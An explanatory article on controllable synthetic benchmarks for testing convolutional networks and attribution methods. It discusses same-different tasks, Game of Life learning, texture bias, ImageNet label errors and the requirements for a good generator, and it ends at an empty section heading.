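# Controllable Synthetic Benchmarks for Testing Neural Networks and Interpretability Methods

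## What is a controllable synthetic benchmark?

A controllable synthetic benchmark is a set of images that a computer program draws and labels by a rule its designers wrote, with settings that control how hard the task is. The program and its settings together form the generator. Researchers use these benchmarks to find the point at which a neural network stops learning, or to check whether a method for explaining a network's output gives the right answer. They mainly study convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image. Because the designers wrote the rule, they know certain answers in advance, such as the correct label of an image or the pixels that determine it. These answers are the ground truth, against which researchers score networks and explanations.

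### An example with two shapes

In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) built a generator that places small square patterns of black and white pixels at random positions on a blank background. The simplest images contain two patterns and are labeled "same" if the patterns match and "different" if they do not. The experimenter can set the width of the patterns, the width of the image and the number of patterns. Ricci and colleagues began with patterns 4 pixels wide in an image 60 pixels wide, where their CNN learned the task easily. They then changed one of these numbers at a time and trained a new network from scratch on 20 million images at each setting.

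Increasing the pattern size from 3 to 7 pixels made no real difference, even though it raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion. But once the image was wider than 60 pixels, more than half of the training runs never did better than guessing. Ricci and colleagues also relabelled the same images by whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and the network learned that task quickly in every run. Since both tasks used the same images, the difficulty had to come from the rule.

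The same program can test explanations, because it can record where it put the patterns. Someone can train a network on the task, then apply a method that highlights the pixels behind its answer. The blank area around the patterns has no bearing on whether they match, so highlights there look like mistakes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) applies this idea to busier pictures, with filled or empty circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes do not predict the shape, so a method that highlights them is wrong. This assumes that the network relies on the pixels the rule refers to. For this reason, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates ground truth about the data from ground truth about the network.

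That assumption can fail even in this tiny example. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) describes a flaw in the generator, which does not ensure that two different patterns have the same number of black pixels. If each pixel is a fair coin flip, two random 4-by-4 patterns have the same number only about 14% of the time. A network could therefore be right about 93% of the time by counting black pixels, without comparing any shapes.

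### From pixels to a class

The CNN in this experiment is small enough to follow from end to end. Its first layer has 8 filters, each a 4-by-4 grid of numbers called weights. At every position in the image, the network multiplies each filter's 16 weights by the 16 pixels underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that the pixels resemble the filter. An activation function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then replaces negative sums with zero. The output is 8 grids, one per filter, that show where in the image each filter's pattern occurs.

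A pooling step then keeps one value (usually the largest) from each 3-by-3 block, moving two steps at a time, which makes each grid about half as wide. Three more rounds of filtering and pooling follow, with 2-by-2 filters that double in number each round. The network then has three fully connected layers of 256 units, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has two outputs, one per class, and the class with the higher output is the network's answer.

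A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In this network, it is 4 pixels wide in the first layer and works out to 6 pixels after the first pooling step, then 12, 24 and finally 48. In a 60-pixel image, the receptive field of a unit in the last grid covers most of the picture and will often contain both patterns. In a 180-pixel image, the largest that Ricci and colleagues tried, the patterns are usually too far apart for that, and only the fully connected layers can combine information about them. This is plausibly part of why image size mattered.

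However, a wide receptive field doesn't guarantee that a network will use distant cues well. *Investigating Neural Architectures by Synthetic Dataset Design* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) tested a U-Net, a CNN that outputs a value for every pixel, on drawings of overlapping rectangles. The task was to work out which rectangle lay on top. The network made poor use of distant cues even though its receptive field covered the whole image. It did better with added layers that directly link distant positions.

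### Training, testing and chance

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights. The training program feeds it a batch of labelled images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct labels. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps thousands or millions of times.

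Researchers usually split their images into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing when to stop or which version to keep, and a test set used only for the final score. In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) trained CNNs to recognise images from cellular automata, which are rules that set each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours' states. They used 8,000 images per rule for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss.

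A generator can make it unnecessary to split images into training and test sets, because it can keep producing new images and almost never repeats one. But *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non--Local Tasks* (2021) warns that if a generator produces too few distinct shapes, a small training set may already contain close copies of everything in the test set.

When a test has equal numbers of images from two classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, the chance level. On 2,000 test images, luck alone can move a guesser's score about two percentage points either way, so a score of 51% is not evidence of learning. Ricci and colleagues counted a run as successful once its accuracy passed 55%. In their successful runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a while and then jumped, so a run stopped too early can look exactly like one that would never have learned.

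Many experiments start from pretrained weights rather than random ones. Lei and colleagues used three CNNs (VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet) pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For fine-tuning, they adjusted only the fully connected layers at the end and left the filters unchanged. For full retraining, they started from the same weights but adjusted every layer. Other researchers use "fine-tuning" more loosely, so a result for a "fine-tuned" network could refer to either procedure. A network fine-tuned with fixed filters may fail just because those filters suit photographs and discard information the new task needs. Consistent with this, Lei and colleagues found that fully retrained networks handled more complex patterns than fine-tuned ones.

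### Attribution methods

An attribution method takes a network and one image and gives each pixel a number that estimates how important it was for the network's output. Plotting these numbers as colours produces a heat map.

The simplest choice is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixel. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, whereas this gradient measures how much the output, such as the score for "same", changes with each pixel. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. The other basic method multiplies this gradient by the pixel's value. Lei and colleagues tested both methods, calling them saliency and input × gradient.

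The gradient and the product of gradient and pixel value can disagree even on a very simple network. Suppose the score is 3*a* + 0.5*b*, where *a* and *b* are two pixels with values 0.1 and 0.9. Pixel *a* looks more important by gradient (3 versus 0.5), but *b* looks more important by product (0.45 versus 0.3). Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, while the product measures how much of the current score comes from that pixel. In a weighted sum, the products add up to the score.

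Multiplying by the value means that a pixel with value zero always gets zero importance. In the two-shapes task, if black is zero, the heat map leaves out every black pixel, although black pixels matter as much as white ones for a match. A common remedy is to measure values from a baseline. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tables of numbers instead of images, does this for data with a linear rule. The ground truth for each column is the absolute value of its weight times the difference between its value and the column's average, divided by the total across columns.

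Both methods also work poorly where the output has levelled off. If a score rises with a pixel until the pixel reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, a pixel at 0.9 has a gradient of zero. Gradient and product both assign it zero relevance, even though setting it to zero would remove its whole contribution to the score.

### Why a network may fail a task

A network might score at chance for any of three reasons: no choice of weights would make it compute the rule, suitable weights exist but there are too few training images to determine the rule, or there are enough images but training doesn't find those weights. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both divide a network's error along these lines.

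The definitions start from the risk, which is the average loss over all the images that could occur. In the version of Jiao and colleagues:

- **Approximation error** is the gap between the lowest risk that any network of the given design can reach and the lowest risk possible for any predictor at all.
- **Statistical error** is the largest gap, over all networks of that design, between the risk and the average loss on the training images.
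- **Optimization error** is the gap between the training loss that the algorithm reached and the lowest training loss the design allows.

On average, the trained network's risk exceeds the best possible risk by at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimization error. A test score reflects only their combined effect, so a low score alone isn't enough to identify which errors caused it. Comparing it with the score on the training images helps a little. If the network does well on those but badly on new ones, it probably needs more training data. If it does badly on both, the cause could still be approximation error, optimization error, or both.

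With a generator, researchers can test the explanations separately. The amount of data is the easiest factor to vary. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) drew images with eight symbols of up to four kinds and trained a network to tell whether the symbols could all form matching pairs. They kept the network and the total of 100 million image presentations the same, but varied the number of distinct images. The network needed at least 100,000 distinct images to reach 90% test accuracy, and at least 500,000 for some runs to reach 100%.

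We can sometimes prove whether a network can represent the rule. Gühring and colleagues review the universal approximation theorem, under which neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. But the required size generally grows with the accuracy, so the theorem does not establish whether a particular network is big enough. The answer is clearer for Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two keeps its state, and any other cell dies or stays dead. A network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters, followed by layers that process one cell at a time, cannot predict two steps ahead whatever its weights, because each cell's state by then depends on a 5-by-5 area.

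In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) set 25 weights by hand in a neural network, which then predicted the game perfectly one step ahead. They also trained the same network from 64 random starts, on a million random boards each, and only three runs (about 4.7%) found the rule. Suitable weights existed and fresh boards were unlimited, so the difficulty was in finding the weights. Networks three times as wide succeeded more than half the time. Training on boards with a particular share of live cells also made success much more likely.

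Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the minimal layout and replaced ReLU with a quadratic function whose coefficients the network learns. All 128 of their runs succeeded. The ReLU version could already represent the rule, so the most natural reading is that the quadratic version made good weights easier to find, although changing the activation function also changes what a network can represent.

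In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) reported that standard learning algorithms did no better than chance at judging whether the shapes in an image are the same, unless the network was first trained on an intermediate step. They suspected an optimization problem, and later work supports this. Five years later, Ramapuram and Webb reached 1% error on a training set of the same 80,000 images without the intermediate step, using newer training techniques and a network with 98.5% fewer parameters. Their reproduction of the original network also began to improve after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

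Theoretical results about failure also need careful reading, because they can depend on the training setup. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) covers parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The gradient is almost the same whichever bits are in the subset, so it provides almost no information for learning the rule, and a deeper or wider network does not help. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient training can learn parities with small enough batches and carefully chosen starting weights.

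The failures that Ricci and colleagues attribute to a limit on what feedforward networks can represent may partly be failures of training. At a single image size, the same network often learned from some random starts and stayed at chance from others, so weights that did better than chance existed. Making the network wider or deeper generally improved the runs that learned but left more runs stuck at chance, which would be odd if capacity were the only problem. Among the runs that did learn, the drop in final accuracy on larger images is more consistent with their interpretation.

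Later work also suggests that training matters a lot. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reuses the task with networks that have no convolutional layers. Accuracy stayed perfect at every image size tested when training substantially changed the network's internal features, but it fell as the images grew when the features stayed close to their starting values. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that CNNs succeeded on a related set of same-different tasks with meta-learning, which trains a network across many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples.

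## Why do existing image datasets fail these tests?

Most research on image recognition uses photographs rather than patterns drawn by a program. Collections such as ImageNet contain over a million labelled photographs, but nobody controls what each one contains, so they are poorly suited to testing what a network can learn or whether an explanation of it is correct. For example, pictures of planes usually also contain sky, so a network that only recognises sky will label many of them correctly.

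### Many cues at once

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, used Caltech101, then a standard collection with 101 categories of objects and one of backgrounds, to test a model they expected to fail. The model imitates only V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. It passes an image through 96 fixed filters, which respond to stripes of 16 orientations and six widths, and a linear classifier learns the categories from the filter outputs. The model has no mechanism for recognising an object that has moved, turned or changed size. Yet it classified 61% of the images correctly with 15 training examples per category and 67% with 30, when guessing would give less than 1%. It matched or beat most of the purpose-built systems of the time.

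They then built a test that looks easier, with only two categories. A program rendered 3D models of cars and planes with a controlled amount of variation in position, size and pose. The V1 model's accuracy dropped quickly as the variation increased, and eventually reached chance. Training on 1,530 images per category instead of 100 helped only a little, so a shortage of examples was not the main reason for the drop.

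The model probably did well on Caltech101 because it could sort the photographs without coping with much variation. Pinto and colleagues point out that the backgrounds differ systematically between categories, and that photographers choose how to frame their subjects. They did not establish which of these regularities the model used, which would be hard with so many mixed together. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach* later used the same model as a baseline, treating its score as a lower bound on how much "trivial regularity" a test set contains. The model had also done well on several standard sets of faces.

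Caltech101 has only about 9,000 images, but *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) gives reason to doubt that a larger collection would fix the problem. The paper introduces BagNet, a network that examines each small square patch of an image separately, estimates how strongly the patch suggests each class, and averages the estimates over all patches. BagNet has no information about how the patches are arranged.

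BagNet's five best guesses included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs when it used patches of 17 by 17 pixels from images 224 pixels wide. This was about as good as AlexNet, the CNN that made deep learning popular in computer vision. With 33-pixel patches, the figure rose to 87.6%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, the network that BagNet modifies. A network can therefore reach most of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

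Some of the patches BagNet relied on are not part of the object. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the tench photographs tend to hold up their catch.

BagNet's success doesn't prove that ordinary networks work the same way, since they could use shape even when patches are enough. But Brendel and Bethge found several similarities. When they scrambled photographs to destroy the overall shape but keep the local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognize. VGG-16 also combined little information from parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined more, so they resemble BagNet less.

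### Texture or shape?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on shape or texture by making the two cues conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue.

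They also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on the training images. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70% on ordinary ImageNet by the five-guess measure, but only 10% on the repainted version.

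Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the original test for texture bias was flawed. Many researchers had accepted for several years that CNNs have this bias. The repainting used in the test transferred colours and bits of contour along with the texture, and it covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture more area. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

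Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but 28% when they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. With modern training methods, the same architecture kept 62%, compared with 76% for people. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

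However, shuffling removed shape more thoroughly than smoothing removed texture. By the study's own measures, and at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture and shuffling left about 18% of the shape. This difference could explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates new edges. It is hard to remove one cue from a photograph without damaging another or adding a new one, which is partly why the dispute has lasted so long. A program that draws images can leave a cue out from the start, and Lei and colleagues used this to study shortcuts.

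### Tests that are too easy

A dataset can also be so easy that very different models get nearly the same score. MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, is the best-known case. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) compares it with a synthetic replacement called MNIST-1D. Its generator starts from ten templates of 12 points each, which resemble the digits 0 to 9 when plotted. It pads, shifts and stretches a template, adds noise and a slope, and reduces the result to a sequence of 40 numbers. A CNN can slide its filters along these sequences as it does across images.

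| Test accuracy (%) | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94 | 32 | 32 |
| Fully connected network | over 99 | 68 | 68 |
| CNN | over 99 | 94 | 56 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | over 99 | 91 | 57 |
| Human expert | over 99 | 96 | about 30 |

Logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the inputs, gets 94% on MNIST, and the three neural networks all exceed 99%. These results are too close to show whether convolution helps. On MNIST-1D, the CNN scores 26 points higher than the fully connected network.

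For the last column, Greydanus rearranged the positions in the sequence, which keeps all the numbers but separates neighbours. The fully connected network does not depend on their order and scored the same, whereas the CNN lost 38 points and fell behind it. This suggests that the CNN's advantage on the original sequences came from patterns among neighbouring values.

MNIST-1D also has fewer training examples by default (4,000, against 60,000 for MNIST), so part of the wider spread may come from the smaller training set rather than from the task itself.

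### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If a network scores 91% on ImageNet, the other 9% may be mistakes by the network or in the labels. For the most thorough recent audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026), seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, with suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

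Errors on this scale can distort comparisons between strong models. Of the 48,114 images that show an ImageNet class, 4,150 have an original label that the annotators rejected. A network that always gave a label the annotators accepted could therefore score at most 91.4% by the original labels. EVA-02, the strongest model in the audit, scored 91.3%, close to that maximum, but by the new labels it was wrong on 8.6% of the images.

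These figures imply that EVA-02 gave the rejected label on at least a third of the 4,150 images. It may have learned the same errors from ImageNet's training labels, though some of the new labels could be wrong too. Either way, a model can score higher on the original labels without being better at recognition.

Relabelling does not reveal the highest attainable score, because careful annotators disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with an earlier relabelling called ReaL. With uncertain cases excluded, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to the new annotation and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two relabellings agreed on only 86% of the images about whether the original label was right.

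The label errors are also concentrated in the images a researcher would use to find the limits of networks. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the same photographs and found 1,892 on which every classifier was marked wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier named.

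This matters for benchmarks made up of images that models got wrong. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. In ImageNet-A, only an estimated 10% of labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. Its images were also ones that a network got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects.

Better annotators would not remove every difficulty, because some problems lie in the images. Courtois and colleagues list three ambiguities of natural data:

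- The information given to the network can be unclear or contradictory, and hidden statistical patterns can link different parts of the image.
- An image may not contain enough information to solve the task.
- So many local and distant cues occur together that an observer cannot tell which of them caused a success or a failure.

One photograph in the ImageNet audit is nearly an example of the second ambiguity. It was labeled "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed the correction by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

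Courtois and colleagues illustrate the effect of hidden patterns with two networks that estimate depth in photographs. When given a drawing of overlapping rectangles, the networks tended to treat the bottom of the picture as closer than the top, although nothing in the drawing justified this. In photographs that is often a good guess, since the ground near the camera usually appears at the bottom. The researchers acknowledge that they expected poor results because the networks had never trained on such drawings. But this particular error suggests that the networks may have used position in the picture to judge depth in photographs, where it would have looked like an understanding of depth.

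### Explanations with no known right answer

Volkov and colleagues also drew a box around each object they labelled. These boxes can't serve as ground truth for heat maps, because the network may have used something outside the box, and a highlight there would then be correct.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* calls the ground truth for real photographs "fundamentally ill-defined" for this reason. If every x-ray of a tumour in a training set has a small cross at the bottom, the network will learn to detect the cross, and a correct heat map will highlight it. A doctor who expects the tumour to be highlighted would reject that map, and might prefer an incorrect one that covered the tumour.

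Plenty of evidence shows that networks use the surroundings of an object. In tests of several architectures, *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found ImageNet classes that the networks detected almost entirely in the background. For the class "basketball", they often responded to the players and the court. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that railway tracks strongly led CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object in the picture had nothing to do with trains.

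But the background doesn't always matter. The forest in a picture of a deer had little effect on the output of Brendel and Bethge's BagNets. The right explanation depends on the class and the network, and often on the individual image.

Covering an object to check whether the network's prediction changes also alters the photograph in other ways. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* describes a picture of a garden spider in its web, where the network classified the animal as "garden spider" and the patches around it as "spider web". When a mask covered the animal, the surrounding patches switched to "garden spider". The same switch occurred when the researchers put the mask on an inpainted version of the picture, in which software had filled in part of the scene. They concluded that the switch probably came from the mask, whose edge affects the network's response to nearby patches, rather than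 from evidence for the spider in the background.

### How people collect photographs

Lei and colleagues complain that most available image sets are "convenience samples with uncharacterizable properties". People gathered pictures that were easy to get, so we don't know how these differ from other pictures of the same things.

Networks can detect such differences even when people cannot. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network learned to tell which of three large, diverse photograph collections an image came from. It was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. A network trained to recognise objects could use the same signals, though this result does not prove that it would.

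Even within a single dataset, the way people took or processed the photographs can reveal the label. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes earlier work by Model and Shamir, who cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each photograph in datasets such as Caltech101. If a classifier can name the object from such a piece, it must be using something about how the picture was taken or processed, such as the lighting or the camera.

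*Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) lists similar findings for biomedical, astronomical and synthetically generated images, so generating images with a program does not by itself solve the problem. The two-shapes generator of Ricci and colleagues had a comparable flaw, because the number of black pixels often revealed the answer.

### What photographs are still needed for

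Despite these complaints, people still want networks to work on photographs. A hospital that plans to use a network on its x-rays needs to know how often the network will be wrong on them, and it can't measure that with drawn shapes. Courtois and colleagues accept that real applications need large natural datasets, and Lei and colleagues concede that cellular automata may lack some of the variety of real photographs. Separate experiments are needed to test whether findings from synthetic images carry over to photographs.

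Pinto and colleagues considered a compromise, a very large collection of photographs taken without the usual biases in framing. They agreed that it would sample the real problem directly, but labelling it would take enormous effort, and it might be too hard for current models to make progress on. It would also be difficult to make an easier version that still tested the same ability. With rendered objects, researchers can start with little variation and add more as models improve.

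Some photographic datasets are partly controlled. ObjectNet, for instance, was designed to control biases in how objects appear. Such datasets can still contain wrong labels, and Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet images they checked are mislabelled.

Volkov and colleagues also used their boxes to cut 38,628 crops out of ImageNet, each with exactly one labelled object. The four supervised models they tested scored between 11 and 14 points lower on the crops than on whole images. Some of this drop probably comes from losing the surroundings, but the marking is also stricter on crops, because a whole photograph may have several labelled objects and the model gets credit for naming any of them.

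## What properties must a benchmark have?

Images drawn by a program can still be a poor test, as the black-pixel flaw in the two-shapes images showed. Courtois and colleagues set out three requirements that would rule out such flaws, and researchers working on other benchmarks have added several more.

### Three requirements

Every image must have exactly one correct answer. Otherwise a correct response can be marked wrong, as with ImageNet photographs that show several objects. Drawn images can have the same problem. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) asks networks to list the lines in a drawing by their endpoints. Swapping a line's endpoints leaves the drawing unchanged, so the ground truth includes each line twice, once in each order.

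The image must also contain enough information to reach the answer. Courtois and colleagues require that some algorithm can work out the exact answer from the image alone, so that a score of 100% is possible in principle. If a program places one object completely behind another, a label that includes the hidden object is correct, but nobody could find that object in the image. A low score might then be the best that any network could get. *CLEVRTEX* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021), a benchmark of rendered 3D scenes, avoids this by starting a scene again if an object is completely out of sight.

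Finally, a network should be able to solve the task only if it has the property under test. If it can reach the answer another way, a high score is not evidence of the property. Courtois and colleagues conclude that the images must be as simple as possible, because any extra detail could be a cue.

Researchers can check that an image has enough information by writing an algorithm that solves the task. Checking that only one kind of network can use that information is much harder, because they have to think of every unintended solution.

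### A worked example with rectangles

The Rectangle Depth Estimation (RDE) set tests whether a network can combine cues from distant parts of an image. Each image is 128 pixels wide and usually shows ten overlapping rectangles, always in the same ten colours. The network must output each pixel's depth, which increases with the number of rectangles beneath the visible one.

Courtois and colleagues' algorithm recovers the depths from three cues:

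- **Colour.** A rectangle can split the one below it into two separate pieces. Each rectangle has a single colour, so matching colours show that the pieces belong together.
- **T-junctions.** Where the edge of one rectangle disappears behind another, the two edges form a T. The bar of the T belongs to the rectangle in front.
- **Convexity.** A rectangle has no notches or holes, so if a visible region has one, the rectangle must continue underneath whatever fills the gap. This settles cases such as a small rectangle lying entirely inside a larger one, where there are no T-junctions.

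These cues give only relative depth. Suppose a red rectangle lies on a blue one, which lies on a green one. Red has two rectangles beneath it and blue has one. If we delete the green rectangle, both numbers fall by one, but a small patch where red meets blue can look the same. From that patch, a network can tell that red is above blue, but not how many rectangles lie beneath each. To work that out, it has to combine many such comparisons across the image. In a photograph, by contrast, a network can often tell that a patch of sky is far away just by recognising it as sky.

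The researchers also removed most images with an unclear answer, for example because a rectangle covers a T-junction or two sides line up. They trained the same U-Net with and without the unclear images and tested both versions on clear ones. They call the version trained on clear images four times better, but in their own measurements it was between 2.5 and 3.7 times better. Part of the improvement may come from training on the same kind of images as in the test.

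The main experiment adds nonlocal layers to the U-Net. Most of these let information from the whole image reach every position in one step. The simplest, global average pooling, gives every position the same image-wide average. Global context uses a weighted average. The Lambda layer condenses the image into a small grid of numbers and combines it with the features at each position, so different positions can get different information. Deformable convolutions instead let a filter shift the points at which it samples the image. All the networks in the table have roughly 870,000 weights.

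| Network | Test loss (× 100) | Pixel pairs with wrong relative depth (%) | Pixels wrong by a factor above 1.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, unclear images included in training | 1.78 | 6.03 | 7.36 |
| U-Net | 0.72 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| With global average pooling | 0.60 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| With global context | 0.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| With deformable convolutions | 0.94 | 2.43 | 2.83 |
| With Lambda | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
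| With Lambda and new position encoding | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The Lambda layer cut the loss by about 60% and the share of wrongly ordered pairs by almost three quarters. More training data alone would probably not have closed this gap, because the plain U-Net was worse even on images it had trained on. Courtois and colleagues also report the difference between test and training loss, which implies a training loss of 0.36 for the plain U-Net and 0.14 for the Lambda version.

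When one rectangle split another in two, the plain U-Net sometimes found the depth of one piece but did not apply it to the other. Courtois and colleagues suggest that, despite the U-Net's wide receptive field, information spreads through it step by step, a bit like diffusion, and that an obstacle can stop the spread.

Deformable convolutions made the results worse, but this is weak evidence against them. They need many extra weights, so the researchers cut the network to 21 filters per layer to keep the total the same, while most of the other networks had around 40. The table also has only one score per network, so a difference as small as 0.28 versus 0.25 could be due to chance. Courtois and colleagues acknowledge that a design that fails on one of their datasets might do very well with a different training recipe.

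### Testing position and colour separately

The Lambda network still made mistakes when other rectangles covered the T-junctions between two rectangles, and it had to infer how far each of the two extended. Courtois and colleagues suspected that these mistakes came from the position encoding, the numbers that represent each pixel's location, and built the Centered Square set to test this.

Each image is black except for one white pixel, and the network must draw a 21-pixel-wide white square around it. The 484 training images have the pixel near the middle, and the 1,452 test images have it further out. A network passes only if moving the pixel moves its output by the same amount. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area that the drawn and correct squares share divided by the total area they cover.

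With a common position encoding added directly to the image features, the network scored 99% on the training images but 25% on the test images, because it had learned to draw squares only in positions it had seen in training. When the researchers kept position separate from image content and changed the encoding's frequencies, the network scored 100% on both sets.

Another version with an encoding only seven pixels wide scored 11.11%. A 7-by-7 square inside the correct 21-by-21 one would get exactly this score (49 pixels out of 441), so the network probably drew the largest square it could. On a task this simple, the score alone can show what went wrong.

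However, the perfect encoding helped only a little on the rectangles. The loss fell from 0.28 to 0.25, while the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose slightly.

The Color Code set addresses a different weakness of RDE, whose ten colours never change, so a network can memorise them. If the colours changed from image to image, the network would have to work out the depth of each colour and then pass it on to every pixel of that colour. Color Code tests only the second step. Its inputs are rows of 128 positions, each with one of ten randomly chosen colours. Every colour has a code, which is visible at half the positions, and the network must fill in the rest. A Transformer, whose layers compare every position with every other, got 99.87% of the missing codes right, while MLP-Mixer, which makes no such comparisons, got 69.77%.

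Courtois and colleagues suspect that the Transformer's remaining errors come from colours that are too similar to tell apart. The errors may instead come from rows that don't contain the answer. If the program hides codes at random, each of the 64 visible codes has a 90% chance of belonging to a different colour from a given hidden code. The chance that all 64 do is 0.9<sup>64</sup>, or about 0.12%, and then a network can only guess. Unless the program prevents such cases, they could account for nearly all of the Transformer's 0.13% error rate.

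### What the generator should provide

The program should produce the labels as well as the images. Levi and van der Wilk wanted to know which parts make up each object, but decided that labelling an existing dataset by hand would be too expensive and too ambiguous (it isn't obvious, for instance, where an arm ends and a hand begins). *KANDINSKYPatterns* (Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller, 2021) defines each rule as a function that returns true or false for any picture of simple coloured shapes. One rule requires two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair must have the same shape, but only one pair may also match in colour. The function can label any number of pictures without a person checking them.

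A large supply of new images makes it harder for a network to succeed by memorising images, but new images can still reuse the same elements. Karazija and colleagues drew all their main scenes with four shapes and 60 surface materials, so they made an extra test set with four new shapes and 25 new materials. The best method scored almost the same on separating objects, 41% instead of 42%, but its reconstructions became much less accurate because it tended to redraw the new objects with shapes and materials from its training images.

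A benchmark also needs negative controls, which match the positive images in everything except the pattern to be learned. Without them, a network can learn some other difference between the classes. Holzinger and colleagues include "almost true" pictures, which follow a similar rule but break the correct one. If all the negative examples were random scatters of shapes, a network that had learned only a rough version of the rule could still get a perfect score.

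Good controls are hard to make, even for people who know the problem well. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) drew images with a main line of three to nine straight segments, which either closed into a loop or stayed open. They put a main line in both classes to keep the classes similar, and added shorter lines as distractions. A BagNet limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels scored close to 90%, even though the task seems to require following the main line across the image. The distracting lines had only long segments, so a short segment with a loose end, which was visible in a single patch, had to belong to an open main line.

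This makes BagNet a useful check on any task meant to require distant cues. If BagNet does well, the task doesn't test what its designers intended.

Researchers also need to control the difficulty, or every network may score near the top, as on MNIST, or near chance. Separate settings for each source of difficulty, like the pattern and image sizes in the two-shapes task, help them find which one causes errors. RDE is weaker in this respect because most of its images have ten rectangles, so the experiment doesn't show how performance changes as the number of rectangles grows. Courtois and colleagues plan to vary this number and then add other shapes and textures.

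It also helps if the same images can be used for two tasks, as when Ricci and colleagues relabelled theirs according to the arrangement within each image. Otherwise, a difference between the images could explain why a network learns one task but not the other.

### Finding where a network goes wrong

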